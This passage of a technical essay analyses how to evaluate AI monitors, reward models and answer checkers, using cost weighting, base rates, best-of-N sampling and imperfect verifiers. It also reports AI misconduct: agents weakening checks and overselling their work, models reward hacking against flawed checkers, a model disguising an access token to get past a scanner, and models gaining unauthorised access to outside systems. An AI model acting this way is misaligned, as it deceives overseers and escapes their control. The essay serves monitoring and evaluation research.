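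In the same example, the model underestimated the patients' risk, so the threshold with the lowest expected cost was 6% rather than 10%. Net benefit keeps the threshold at 10% and penalises the model for its inaccurate probabilities, while expected cost lets the user move the threshold. Expected cost probably suits AI monitors better, since developers usually tune the threshold anyway and often have no reason to treat the scores as probabilities.

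If the base rate is also unknown, a developer can combine it with the price:

x = π × c(miss) / (π × c(miss) + (1 − π) × c(alarm))

*Elaboration on Two Points* describes cost curves, which plot expected cost, rescaled to between 0 and 1, against this quantity. A detector with a fixed threshold is a straight line from its FPR at x = 0 to its miss rate at x = 1. Monitor A's line is flat at 0.10, and Monitor B's rises from 0.001 to 0.40. They cross at x = 0.25, so to choose between the monitors, the developer only has to judge whether x is above or below 0.25. *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (2025) explains that the curve for a detector with an adjustable threshold follows whichever threshold's line is lowest at each value of x.

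Averaging over every possible ratio of the harm from a miss to the harm from a false alarm is less useful. According to *A Consequentialist Critique*, the Brier score does this by giving equal weight to every threshold probability from 0 to 100%. Half of the weight therefore goes to ratios at which a miss is less harmful than a false alarm, and only 1% to ratios at which a miss is more than 99 times as harmful. *A Consequentialist Critique* proposes a version that averages only over a range the user considers plausible.

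### The Gemini probes under two sets of weights

The January 2026 study by Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind, which compared probes and language models at spotting cyberattack requests, shows how much the price can matter. Each detector's test error is a weighted average of its error rates on nine sets of prompts:

| Prompts | Error | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary traffic (short; long) | false alarms | 50 |
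| Hard negatives (short; multi-turn) | false alarms | 2 |
| Attacks (short; multi-turn; long; known jailbreaks; attacks that Gemini rewrote as stories) | misses | 5 |

The long prompts from ordinary traffic average over 900,000 tokens, and the long attack prompts place a harmful request before, after or between whole code repositories.

These weights multiply error rates, not individual errors, so they reflect both the base rate and how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. Kramár and colleagues chose each probe's threshold on validation data that contained only short attacks and short ordinary prompts. With weights of 5 and 50 on those two sets, one miss counts as much as about 100 false alarms if 0.1% of prompts are attacks, and about 1,000 if 0.01% are. The weight of 2 for hard negatives affected the test error but not the thresholds.

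An appendix gives results from an earlier weighting, in which misses had a weight of 1 instead of 5, so a miss counted one-fifth as much relative to a false alarm.

| Detector | Test error at 5:2:50 | Test error at 1:2:50 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.04% (1st) | 1.32% (8th) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.21% (2nd) | 0.94% (4th) |
| Rolling attention probe, selected for further tests | 2.64% (6th) | 0.88% (2nd) |
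| Rolling attention probe with 20 heads | 2.74% (7th) | 0.87% (1st) |
| Plain attention probe | 3.53% (9th) | 0.94% (3rd) |

An attention probe learns which tokens to give the most weight. The rolling version takes the highest average over any ten consecutive tokens, so harmless text can't dilute a short harmful passage. The first ranking has 16 detectors. The second has 15 because it leaves out a probe trained on long prompts, which came third in the first ranking. Errors are comparable only within a column.

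Flash falls from first to eighth when misses are given less weight. It answers yes or no and has no threshold to adjust, so its verdicts and error rates are the same under both weightings. It misses fewer multi-turn and rewritten attacks than most of the probes but flags more hard negatives, so the lower weight on misses reduces its advantage.

Kramár and colleagues chose the probes' thresholds again under each weighting. When misses had the lower weight, the 20-head probe's false alarms on short ordinary prompts fell from 0.5% to 0.11%, while its misses rose from 11% to 18% on short attacks and from 51% to 70% on rewritten ones. Flash was not adjusted in this way, so the comparison is somewhat unfair to it. In a separate test, changing the prompt shifted the language models' balance between misses and false alarms, but no new prompt beat the original on both.

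The plain attention probe's rise to third place is more worrying, because it misses 92% of the long attacks. But it raises no false alarms on long ordinary prompts, which have a weight of 50, and at the lower weight its missed long attacks add little to its average error. A weighted average treats the mix of attacks as fixed, but an attacker who discovered this weakness could hide every request in a large code repository. Kramár and colleagues report the error rates for each set separately, so readers can see the problem.

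They changed the weighting because the earlier one seemed to give fewer false alarms but "extremely high false negative rates". Trying a weighting and then revising it is a sensible way to find out what one is willing to accept, but it means the main ranking uses a weighting chosen after seeing some results. They say they changed it only once, and they publish both tables. They also sometimes measured a score with hard limits on false-positive rates, but found its sudden jumps confusing.

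The exact ranking is uncertain under either weighting because the error bars are wide. At 5:2:50, the best probes did not differ significantly from each other, and the gap of 0.01 points between the top two at 1:2:50 is too small to matter. Test error also leaves out the cost of running the detector, which is less than a ten-thousandth as much for the probes as for the language models. Vickers and colleagues suggest subtracting the burden of a test from its net benefit, and a developer could do the same with computing costs.

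### When the price is a guess

One objection to this weighting is that nobody knows how much harm a rare catastrophe would do. A developer can estimate the damage from a deleted folder, but not from an agent that disables its own safeguards or helps someone make a weapon. A developer free to choose the weight given to a miss could justify almost any detector, and a high enough weight would justify flagging everything.

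A developer who won't say how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm still has to choose a detector, and that choice implies something about the answer. Vickers and colleagues make a similar point about doctors. If nobody can say whether a 40% risk of cancer is high enough for a biopsy, a model that estimates the risk is of no use to doctors. Smits notes that a rough idea of which error matters more is often enough.

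The developer can therefore report the range of costs over which each detector is better. Suppose a false alarm takes two minutes of a reviewer's time, which costs $2. Monitor B is then better if the average missed action does less than about $660 of damage, and Monitor A is better if it does more. Above about $18,000, having people check every action would be cheaper than relying on either monitor, if those people made no mistakes. Many developers could say whether their average miss does more or less than $660 of damage, even if they couldn't estimate the amount. For the Gemini study, readers know only that Flash loses first place somewhere between weights of 5 and 1.

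Only the damage that an alarm would have prevented counts here. If a monitor reads transcripts a day later, after stolen data has left the company, catching the theft may be worth little, however serious it is. Similarly, in medicine, a more effective treatment justifies a lower risk threshold for giving it. In an example from Vickers and colleagues, a drug with a 1% risk of a serious side effect is worth giving to patients with a 10% risk of a heart attack if it prevents a tenth of heart attacks, and to patients with a 5% risk if it prevents a fifth.

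If plausible estimates of the cost of a miss run from $100 to $1 billion, the range is too wide to settle which monitor to use. Provost and Fawcett propose keeping every detector that would be best at some cost, and choosing among them when the costs become clearer. A developer could also set a separate cost for each type of action, and use Monitor A for actions that could do great damage and Monitor B for the rest.

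Giving every miss the same average weight can also hide differences in how much damage each one does. Suppose ten of the 1,000 harmful actions each do 1,000 times as much damage as any of the others. If Monitor A misses two of these ten and Monitor B misses none, A's 100 misses do as much damage as 2,098 ordinary ones, compared with 400 for B. Monitor B would then be better however heavily misses are weighted against false alarms, despite its lower catch rate. *SentryBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents in public safety, avoids this problem by giving each scenario its own weights for missing a real emergency and for acting unnecessarily.

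The cost of a false alarm may not be constant either. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who becomes less reliable as more actions arrive for approval, and chooses the threshold that minimises the total cost, including the cost of the reviewer's own mistakes. If Monitor A's 99,900 false alarms made reviewers careless, each would cost more than a false alarm from Monitor B, which raises 999. A miss would then have to cost more than 330 of B's false alarms for A to be the better choice.

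## Reward models and answer checkers

Reward models and answer checkers detect good answers instead of harmful actions. Developers use them to pick the best of several answers or to decide which answers to reinforce in training. Here a positive is a correct answer, and a false positive is a wrong answer that the checker accepts. The base rate π is the fraction of the generating model's answers that are correct.

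### Accuracy on pairs

The usual test of a reward model uses two answers to the same prompt, one better than the other, and counts how often the better one gets the higher score. When a reward model learns from such pairs, the standard Bradley–Terry formulation turns the scores r₁ and r₂ of two answers into a probability

P(answer 1 is better) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂))

and training raises this probability for the answers marked as better.

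Every pair contains one better and one worse answer, so the base rate is 50% no matter who builds the test. Neither class is more common, so a reward model can't raise its accuracy by favouring one. For this reason, Collot and colleagues accept accuracy here, though they reject it for choosing judges.

Pairwise accuracy is closely related to AUROC and also doesn't involve a threshold, but it only compares answers to the same prompt. A reward model could therefore have a pairwise accuracy of 100% even if it scored every answer to an easy question above every answer to a hard one. Such a model would be a poor checker if the same threshold were used for all questions.

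RewardBench 2, by Malik and colleagues, sets one right answer against three wrong ones in five of its six subject areas. A reward model that scores the right answer above each wrong one 90% of the time would score it above all three 73% of the time (0.9³), if the comparisons were independent. Leading reward models score 20 or more points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original RewardBench, but the prompts are also new, so the format probably explains only part of the drop.

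The sixth area, Ties, has questions with several right answers, such as "Name a colour of the rainbow." A reward model has to score every right answer above every wrong one. It also does better if the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones. A reward model that scored "red" far above "green" would train a language model to say "red", even though both answers are equally good.

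### Sampling until the checker accepts

The base rate also matters when a developer generates many answers and keeps one. In rejection sampling, the model generates answers to a question until the checker accepts one. The chance that the accepted answer is right is the checker's precision at a base rate of π, the model's success rate on that question. The checker accepts a share π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR of all answers, so the average number of attempts is 1 divided by that share. The next table gives the precision and the average number of attempts for checkers with the error rates of Monitors A and B.

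| Success rate of the model | Checker A: accuracy, attempts | Checker B: accuracy, attempts | Perfect checker: attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90%, 2 | 99.8%, 3.3 | 2 |
| 10% | 50%, 5.6 | 98.5%, 16 | 10 |
| 1% | 8%, 9 | 86%, 143 | 100 |

On a question that the model gets right half the time, Checker A is good enough for many purposes. At a success rate of 1%, it accepts an answer after about nine attempts, and that answer is nearly always wrong. Checker B takes longer than a perfect checker because it rejects 40% of the right answers, but most of the answers it accepts are right. J is higher for A, so it would be a bad guide to choosing between the two checkers at this success rate.

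Checker A could still be useful as a first filter. It accepts one right answer for every 111 attempts, compared with 167 for B, but it also accepts about 11 wrong answers for each right one, and a second checker would have to remove them.

### Large budgets and the corner of the ROC curve

Both checkers have fixed thresholds. If a checker gives scores, a developer can either raise the threshold and allow more attempts, or use best-of-N, which generates N answers and keeps the one with the highest score. In *ROC-n-reroll*, Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025) prove that for a given question, the accuracy of both methods depends only on the model's success rate and the checker's ROC curve.

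With two answers, the checker's choice matters only if one is right and the other wrong. It then picks the right one with a probability equal to its AUROC on that question, so

accuracy of best-of-2 = π² + 2π(1 − π) × AUROC

Pairwise accuracy therefore measures exactly what a developer needs to know for best-of-2, but it can be badly misleading when the checker picks from more answers. Suppose two checkers have the ROC curves of Probes D and E, which share an AUROC of 0.75. Checker D scores half of the right answers above every wrong one, and Checker E scores half of the wrong answers below every right one. The formula that Dorner and colleagues derive for best-of-N gives the following accuracies for a question that the model gets right 1% of the time.

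| Answers generated | Checker D | Checker E |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| 10 | 5.4% | 2.0% |
| 100 | 40% | 2.0% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 2.0% |

For very large budgets, only the bottom-left corner of the ROC curve matters, where the checker accepts almost nothing. If the curve starts at the origin, the odds that the chosen answer is right approach

π / (1 − π) × slope of the curve at the origin

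Checker E's slope is 2, so it can at most double the odds, from 1 to 99 to 2 to 99. Checker D accepts half of the right answers at a false positive rate of zero, so accuracy with checker D approaches 100%. Rejection sampling has the same limits.

When the budget is small, the results of rejection sampling depend on the opposite corner, where the checker accepts almost everything. With an average of two attempts, rejection sampling reaches 2.0% with Checker E and 1.5% with Checker D. A developer who ran a small trial would choose the wrong checker.

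Dorner and colleagues prove that this problem is general. No matter how many budgets a developer has tried up to some limit, the results fit both a checker that will eventually be perfect and one that will never improve further. This holds even if the ROC curve is concave, meaning that each loosening of the threshold gains fewer right answers per wrong one. If the curve is not concave, accuracy could even fall to zero.

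They also prove that, for concave curves, rejection sampling is at least as accurate as best-of-N when both generate the same number of answers on average. Rejection sampling stops as soon as an answer passes, while best-of-N always generates all N. Best-of-N is easier to run in parallel, and the compute it needs is known in advance.

Their experiments used open-weight Qwen and Llama models as both generators and checkers on the mathematics benchmarks GSM8K and MATH500. On one GSM8K question, the checkers gave almost the same best-of-N accuracy up to three answers and then diverged. Over the whole GSM8K test set, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-32B were equally good checkers at small budgets but not at larger ones. Rejection sampling outperformed best-of-N on both benchmarks except at large budgets. The formulas closely fitted the results for individual questions, but this is weaker evidence than it seems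 because the researchers estimated each ROC curve from the same 1,000 answers they used to simulate the two methods.

### Rewards when right answers are rare

Reinforcement learning with a checker has a similar problem. The model generates a group of answers to each question, the checker rewards those it accepts, and training makes the rewarded answers more likely. If the model answers a question correctly 1% of the time, 92% of the answers that Checker A rewards are wrong, compared with 14% for Checker B.

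Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured how the share of false positives rises with difficulty in *Mining or Synthesis?*. Qwen3-8B answered each mathematics problem up to eight times, and a program compared its final answers with the answer key. Three mathematics PhDs then checked 100 accepted answers at each of three levels of difficulty, without knowing the level.

| Attempts before the program accepted some answers and rejected others | False positives among accepted answers |
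|---|---|
| 2 | 28% |
| 3–4 | 35% |
| 5–8 | 49% |

These figures count a correct final answer with unsound reasoning as a false positive, so they are much higher than the share of wrong final answers. Bayes' rule predicts this rise at a constant FPR, but the program may also make more mistakes on harder problems. When two language models repeated the check, the trend was the same but the figures were far lower (24% and 13% at the hardest level).

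More attempts per problem also produced more training data but not a better model. With two attempts per problem, Llama 3.1 8B trained on 5,246 pairs of accepted and rejected answers and averaged 21.7% on five mathematics benchmarks. With 16 attempts, it trained on 16,241 pairs and averaged 20.7%. Rao and colleagues attribute this to both lucky guesses and the larger changes a model has to make to learn answers it seldom produces.

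### Random errors and repeated errors

Low precision doesn't always ruin training. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) analyses GRPO, a common training method that compares each answer's reward with the average for its group. The paper assumes that the checker errs at random, so it may reject a wrong answer that it accepted before. In this analysis, whether the model's accuracy rises or falls depends only on the sign of J. If J is positive, the model eventually gives only right answers, however rare they were at first. With Checker A, a right answer earns a reward 90% of the time and a wrong one 10% of the time, so right answers do better on average even when most rewards go to wrong ones.

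This is a good argument for J over precision, but J alone doesn't determine the speed of learning. In their formula, speed is proportional to

J / √(q × (1 − q))

where q is the share of answers that the checker rewards. This is the ratio that determines how well a judge can tell two models' violation rates apart, so Checker A is again ahead only above about 21%. At a success rate of 1%, Checker B's speed is about 2.8 times that of A. However, the formula assumes large groups. In groups of eight, about 95% of B's groups would contain no rewarded answer and teach the model nothing, and by the same reasoning A would then be slightly faster.

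Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by adding random errors to the rewards of a small model learning to write Python. Accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative, but results at the same J varied with the type of error. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that at a J of 0.3 the model scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 without errors.

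Dorner and colleagues reach a very different limit for a checker that always gives the same verdict on the same answer. Reinforcement learning usually penalizes a policy for moving away from the original model. They prove that as this penalty shrinks to zero, the best policy approaches the distribution that rejection sampling produces. If Checker A's errors were consistent in this way, a model that starts with a 1% success rate would end up right only 8% of the time, because a wrong answer that always passes receives the same reward as a right one.

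The two results therefore differ in whether errors repeat, and many real errors do. If a set of unit tests misses a bug, it will accept the same faulty program every time. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, tested the effect by training small models on 250 basic Python tasks. One group of models was rewarded for passing the original tests, about three per task, and the other for passing about 105 newer tests per task. The original tests inflated the first group's training reward by 8.37 percentage points. For one of the three model families, Zhang audited all 2,821 rewarded programs that passed the original tests but failed the newer ones, and confirmed that about 48% were wrong. Most of the others failed because of problems with the newer tests.

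But the harm was small. On new tasks, that family's models were only 0.20 points better when trained with the newer tests, with an upper limit of 0.75. The share of false positives did not grow during the 400 training steps, so the models had apparently not learned to exploit them. The tasks are easy, so right answers were probably common, and larger models or longer training might give a different result.

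### Errors that a model learns to exploit

Damage is much greater when a model can learn to trigger a false positive. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) built deliberately flawed checkers for sums with decimals. One accepted any answer that contained the word "python". The model learned to write code and invent its output. Its accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a correct checker, according to Gupta and Joshi. When the trigger word was "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%, because the model could add the word and still do the arithmetic.

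Error rates measured before training did not predict these outcomes. A checker could cause a complete collapse even if it accepted very few wrong answers at first. Another checker accepted nearly right answers, and its FPR rose to almost 100% by about step 50. Neither J nor precision, measured on the original model's answers, would have predicted this.

The same thing happens with checkers that nobody has sabotaged. Gupta and Joshi describe a language-model judge that accepted empty reasoning openers. After a model was trained against this judge, 94% of its outputs were just the words "Thought Process:". They find that programs that match final answers generally err by rejecting right answers, while language models that judge answers generally err by accepting wrong ones. On MATH500, one program had no false positives and 10.4% false negatives, while a language model had 33.6% false positives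 and 16.2% false negatives. A developer who replaces a matching program with a language model may therefore be exchanging errors that slow learning for errors that the trained model can exploit.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on programming tasks, using one of two language models as the checker. With the larger checker, the score on separate tasks peaked at 0.871, close to the 0.900 reached with real unit tests. With the smaller one, it peaked at 0.704 and then declined, while the checker's rewards kept rising. Both checkers accepted over 90% of right answers, but the smaller one had lower precision. Plesner and colleagues caution against attributing the difference in scores to precision, because precision also falls when the trained model gives fewer right answers, and they ran each experiment only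 once.

A developer who sees only the rewards may not notice that training is going wrong. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) shows that what a developer observes during training is generally not enough to detect errors that the verifier accepts. Someone has to audit a sample of answers for correctness, and the developer can also use the results to steer training away from these errors.

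### Benchmark scores and trained models

Training a model with every candidate reward model is expensive, so developers hope that benchmark accuracy will predict the results. It predicts best-of-N results fairly well. Malik and colleagues used each of 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 answers on seven benchmarks, and each model's average result correlated at 0.87 with its score on RewardBench 2.

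Benchmark scores were much worse at predicting the results of reinforcement learning. The same language model was trained separately with each of 17 reward models, and those with very low scores gave poor results. But reward models that scored anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good language models. Some high-scoring reward models produced much worse language models, mainly because the reward models were built on a different base model from the one being trained.

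Other studies also find that the choice of benchmark matters. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) trained language models with 17 reward models and found that accuracy on an existing multilingual benchmark explained less than 10% of the variation in results, while accuracy on a new benchmark, CARE, explained more than 60%. *R-Align* (2026) studied reward models that write out their reasons. Accuracy predicted training results only weakly, but on one benchmark a score that also checked the reasons had a correlation of 0.947 with training results. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) calls the difference between benchmark accuracy and the quality of the trained model the "proxy gap", and reports a higher correlation for its own benchmark than for others. In all three studies, the best predictor was the measure the researchers were proposing,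 so an independent comparison would be more convincing.

Malik and colleagues suggest that developers copy the way the highest-scoring reward model was trained, starting from a base model related to the one they want to improve. The paper advises against simply downloading that reward model.

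## How often harmful actions occur in real use

More than half of Monitor B's alarms are real if over 0.17% of the actions it reads are harmful. To check whether the rate is that high, a developer needs a measurement from real use. Published rates range from 29% of coding runs to seven in 481 million transcripts, mostly because people counted different things. The events range from minor faults to break-ins, and the units from a single response to a whole working session. Some studies reported cases flagged by a model, while others reported confirmed cases.

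### Malicious requests

*PreAct-Bench* uses 8% as a proxy for how often models misbehave. This is the share of malicious queries in two collections of chatbot conversations, ToxicChat and WildChat.

It may not be a very close proxy. A model can do harm because a user asks for it and the model complies, or because the model does something harmful during an innocent task. If m is the share of malicious requests, c is how often the model complies with them, and h is how often it does harm during innocent tasks, then

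share of harmful responses = m × c + (1 − m) × h

Suppose 8% of requests are malicious (m), the model complies with 1% of those (c), and it responds harmfully to 0.01% of the other requests (h). Then about 0.09% of responses are harmful, a ninetieth of the share of malicious requests. The values of c and h are invented, but any model that refuses most malicious requests will have a base rate of harmful responses well below 8%, unless it often misbehaves without being asked.

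For a detector that screens requests to a public chatbot, a malicious share of 8% could be about right, depending on what counts as malicious. Anthropic's weapons classifiers block about 0.05% of production queries, partly because they cover a much narrower kind of misuse.

### Coding agents in everyday work

*Wink* (Nanda, Khan and colleagues, 2026) ran language-model classifiers over about 42,800 coding-agent runs, sampled at random from five weeks of use at Meta. The classifiers flagged 29.2% of the runs. The most common faults were ignoring the user's instructions (16%) and repeatedly failing to use a tool properly (14%). Unrequested changes (6.6%) and endless loops (5.2%) were less common. Most of these faults only waste a developer's time.

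The 29.2% is a flag rate, which differs from the true rate if the classifiers make mistakes. Rearranging the formula for precision gives

π = flag rate × precision / TPR

Nanda and colleagues wanted each classifier to have a precision of at least 80%. If the combined flags are 80% precise, the classifiers caught a fault in about 23% of runs. The true share also includes runs whose faults they missed, so it would be 39% if they caught 60% of all faulty runs.

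*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) covers 20,574 real sessions, in which a language model found 16,118 episodes where an agent departed from what the developer wanted. There were about 0.78 episodes per session, but some sessions may contain several, so the share of sessions with a problem could be much lower than 78%. People who checked the model's findings judged 93% of them correct.

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) looked for more serious behaviour in about 8,600 sessions, some from the public collection SWE-chat and the rest from coding work at Transluce, the research organisation that published the study. A language-model judge looked for overselling, such as an agent saying it had converted a set of tests when it had deleted one that it couldn't convert. It also looked for monitor evasion, in which an agent weakens checks on its work without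 permission. The judge marked a case as severe if it was flagrant or had serious consequences.

| Severe cases, share of sessions | SWE-chat | Transluce's own work |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor evasion | 1.9% | 0.0% |
| Overselling | 1.8% | 0.1% |

These are also a judge's verdicts. Zhang refined the judge's instructions particularly to avoid false positives among the severe cases, which may have made it miss more severe cases that were real.

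### Developers' own counts

OpenAI monitors its employees' coding agents and, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand, checked tens of millions of runs in five months. About 1,000 conversations raised an alert of moderate severity, or at most about one in 10,000, and many came from staff deliberately testing the system. No real conversation reached the highest severity level, which is meant for behaviour such as coherent scheming.

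*Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on the document Anthropic published with Claude Mythos Preview, gives results from the company's monitoring. The model got around restrictions in under 0.01% of completions (single outputs) and was clearly dishonest in under 0.0002%.

The largest search is also the one with confirmed cases. In September 2026, Anthropic described four incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. After finding the fourth, the company had widened its search to 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9%. Claude reviewed those and found seven runs from the same four incidents, and nothing else as serious. The first scan flagged about 1.3 million transcripts for each of these runs, so treating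 its flag rate as the rate of harm would be a large overestimate.

Even the rate of confirmed incidents depends on the denominator. Seven in 481 million transcripts is about one in 69 million, but many of those transcripts came from work in which such an incident could hardly happen. Anthropic had earlier searched about 141,000 cybersecurity transcripts in which it thought the model could have reached the internet, and found three of the incidents. These involved six runs, a rate of about one in 24,000. That search overlooked a set of transcripts containing the fourth incident, so a confirmed count is a minimum.

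| Source | What it counts | Unit | Share | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *PreAct-Bench* | malicious requests | query | 8% | two chat datasets |
| Nanda and colleagues | mostly minor faults | run | 29.2% | flags |
| Zhang, SWE-chat | severe monitor evasion | session | 1.9% | judge's verdicts |
| SecurityBrief New Zealand, on OpenAI | moderate-severity alerts | conversation | at most about 0.01% | flags, many from tests |
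| *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, on Anthropic | getting round restrictions | completion | under 0.01% | monitoring results |
| Anthropic | unauthorised access to real systems | transcript | 7 in 481 million | confirmed |

Monitor B's precision would be 92% at the SWE-chat rate and about 6% at a rate of 0.01%. If it were looking for the seven runs among 481 million, about one alarm in 115,000 would be real. The base rate depends on which harm the monitor is meant to catch, so a single figure for deployment is of little use until the developer specifies that harm.

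### Incidents without a denominator

Many reports of misbehaviour only describe cases, so they cannot give a base rate. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups its examples into four kinds: exploiting a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, reaching data that required a fee or an access token, and using link shorteners to evade a tool's limits. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal. Calculating a rate from these examples would require knowing how many runs Anthropic searched and how many cases the search missed.

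Catalogues of public incidents have the same limitation. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) lists 13 incidents without an attacker in 2025 and 77 in the first ten months of 2026, while incidents with an attacker rose from 50 to 59. If companies gave agents six times as much work in 2026, the sixfold rise in incidents without an attacker left the rate per task unchanged. More reporting could also explain some of the rise. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, found that 81 of 336 records in which an agent acted involved actual harm, and they warn that this 24% describes their collection and not the risk in deployment.

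Incident catalogues are more useful for deciding what to test. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* lists 72 incidents outside research settings, and 62 of them had no attacker. A developer who tests a monitor only on hijacked agents would leave out the most common kind of publicly known incident.

### Steps, tasks and users

Mythos Preview's rate of under 0.01% can't be compared directly with the 1.9% for SWE-chat, because the first is per completion and the second is per session. An agent may produce hundreds of completions in a session. If every session had 100 completions, and no session had more than one bad completion, a rate of 0.01% per completion would be 1% per session.

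False-positive rates change with the unit as well. If a monitor has a 1% chance of flagging each harmless step and its errors are independent, the chance that it flags a harmless task of 100 steps at least once is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 63%

A user who runs five such tasks in a day has a 99% chance of at least one false alarm. In practice, a monitor's false alarms often cluster, for instance in security work, so the chance of at least one false alarm per task is probably lower than 63%, though it can't be lower than 1%.

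Mixing rates per step with rates per task can therefore give a very inaccurate precision. Suppose this monitor catches 90% of harmful steps, and 10% of tasks contain one harmful step. A developer who combines the base rate per task with the error rates per step will calculate a precision of 91%. If all the rates are measured per task, the precision is 14%.

Converting a base rate from actions to tasks requires knowing how the harmful actions are distributed across tasks. Suppose 0.1% of all actions are harmful, every task has 100 actions, and Monitor B flags a task if it flags any action in it. Assuming independent errors, it flags 9.5% of harmless tasks.

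| Harmful actions in each harmful task | Share of tasks that are harmful | Harmful tasks flagged | Flagged tasks that are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 64% | 43% |
| 10 | 1% | 99.99% | 9.6% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 100% | 1.0% |

The precision per action is 37.5% in every row, but the share of flagged tasks that are harmful ranges from 43% to 1%.

Some harm is visible only in the task as a whole. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. A scanner blocked it after detecting an access token. The model then split the token into two disguised fragments and reassembled them when the program ran. Each step could look acceptable by itself, so a developer who labels single actions might record no harm. OpenAI responded by adding a monitor that reviews the model's whole sequence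 of actions.

### Harm concentrated in a few settings

In Zhang's study, severe monitor evasion occurred in 1.9% of SWE-chat sessions and almost none of Transluce's 3,671 sessions. At the SWE-chat rate, Transluce would have had about 70 cases. The average over both collections is 1.1%, which doesn't match the rate in either one. The two groups of users may have had different tasks, models or habits. Zhang warns against comparing models on these data because each model ran on a different, non-random set of sessions.

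Anthropic's incidents were even more concentrated. All seven runs came from cybersecurity tests built by one outside partner, in which a misconfiguration left internet access open although the prompt told the model it had none. When Anthropic recreated this situation in a simulation, with no solution inside the permitted scope, Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. The same kind of behaviour can therefore have a rate of one in tens of millions across all of a company's transcripts and 80% in one unusual setting. (The simulation may not predict behaviour on real systems very well, as Anthropic acknowledges.)

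Knowing where harm is concentrated can help a developer more than having a better monitor. Suppose all harmful actions occur in 1% of the work, where 10% of actions are harmful, so 0.1% of actions overall are harmful. If Monitor A reads everything, its precision is 0.9%. If it reads only the risky work, it catches just as many harmful actions and its precision is 50%.

The developer may be mistaken about where harm occurs. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) examined 22 incidents, of which 12 occurred in evaluations, six in internal tests and only one in deployment. Evaluations may well provoke more of this behaviour, but developers also read evaluation transcripts closely, and a similar incident on a customer's computer may go unnoticed.

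Concentration also makes a sample less informative than its size suggests. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* reports that problems persist across neighbouring sessions in the same repository. If sessions come in groups of m, and ρ is the correlation between two sessions in a group, n sessions give about as much information about the average rate as

n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. The study's 20,574 sessions came from 1,639 repositories, or about 12.6 each. With a correlation of 0.2, which is only an illustration, they would be worth about 6,200 independent sessions.

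### Repeated acts and single catastrophes

How often a model repeats a harmful act affects how good a monitor has to be. A monitor that catches 20% of acts will catch at least one of 20 independent repeats with probability

1 − 0.8²⁰ = 99%

A monitor that catches only 20% of harmful actions but raises very few false alarms can be adequate for a repeated harm such as overselling, because one catch may be enough for the developer to investigate and find the rest. If the harm is a single catastrophic act, the same monitor has only a 20% chance of catching it, and nothing afterwards makes up for a miss.

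The 99% figure assumes that the monitor's misses are independent. If the monitor always catches one kind of act in five and never catches the others, 20 repeats of one kind give it no better chance than a single act. Real repeats are likely to fall somewhere between these cases. In one of the Anthropic incidents, four runs of the same test all attacked the same target. With independent misses, the 20% monitor would catch at least one of the four attacks 59% of the time. But the attacks probably look alike, so whatever made the monitor miss the first might make it miss the others.

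The other three incidents were single runs. A monitor would still have more than one chance to catch each of them, because the runs lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, and Mythos 5 published three versions of a malicious software package during its run. But an alarm on the third version would not prevent the damage from the first.

### Scores over a range of base rates

Most developers don't know their base rate to within a factor of ten, so they can report a detector's scores over a range of rates and state the unit and the kind of harm. A table for Monitors A and B could look like this.

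| Harmful share of actions | Precision of A | Precision of B | A costs less if a miss is worse than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.3% | 86% | 33 false alarms |
| 0.1% | 0.9% | 37.5% | 330 false alarms |
| 0.01% | 0.09% | 5.7% | 3,300 false alarms |
| 0.001% | 0.009% | 0.6% | 33,000 false alarms |

A developer who considers a miss as bad as 20 false alarms should choose B at every base rate in this range, and one who considers it as bad as 100,000 should choose A. If the number is between 33 and 33,000, the choice depends on the base rate, and only in that case would a better measurement of the base rate help the developer choose. Precision changes with the base rate across the whole range, so a review team that could work with Monitor B at the highest base rate in the table would be reading almost nothing but false alarms at the lowest.

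The range should also allow for changes over time. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* found that problems became less common over time, but violations of users' constraints and inaccurate reports by agents made up a growing share of them. In the runs at Meta, assuming Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 had similar work, switching from Sonnet to Opus would have lowered the share of runs in which the agent ignored instructions from 18.7% to 13.2% but raised the share with endless loops from 2.2% to 3.6%. These base rates are dated because both models are now old.

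### Samples with no harmful cases

If reviewers find no harmful cases in n tasks, the rule of three puts the upper 95% limit on the base rate at 3/n. If they rely on a detector that misses some cases, the limit becomes

3 / (n × TPR)

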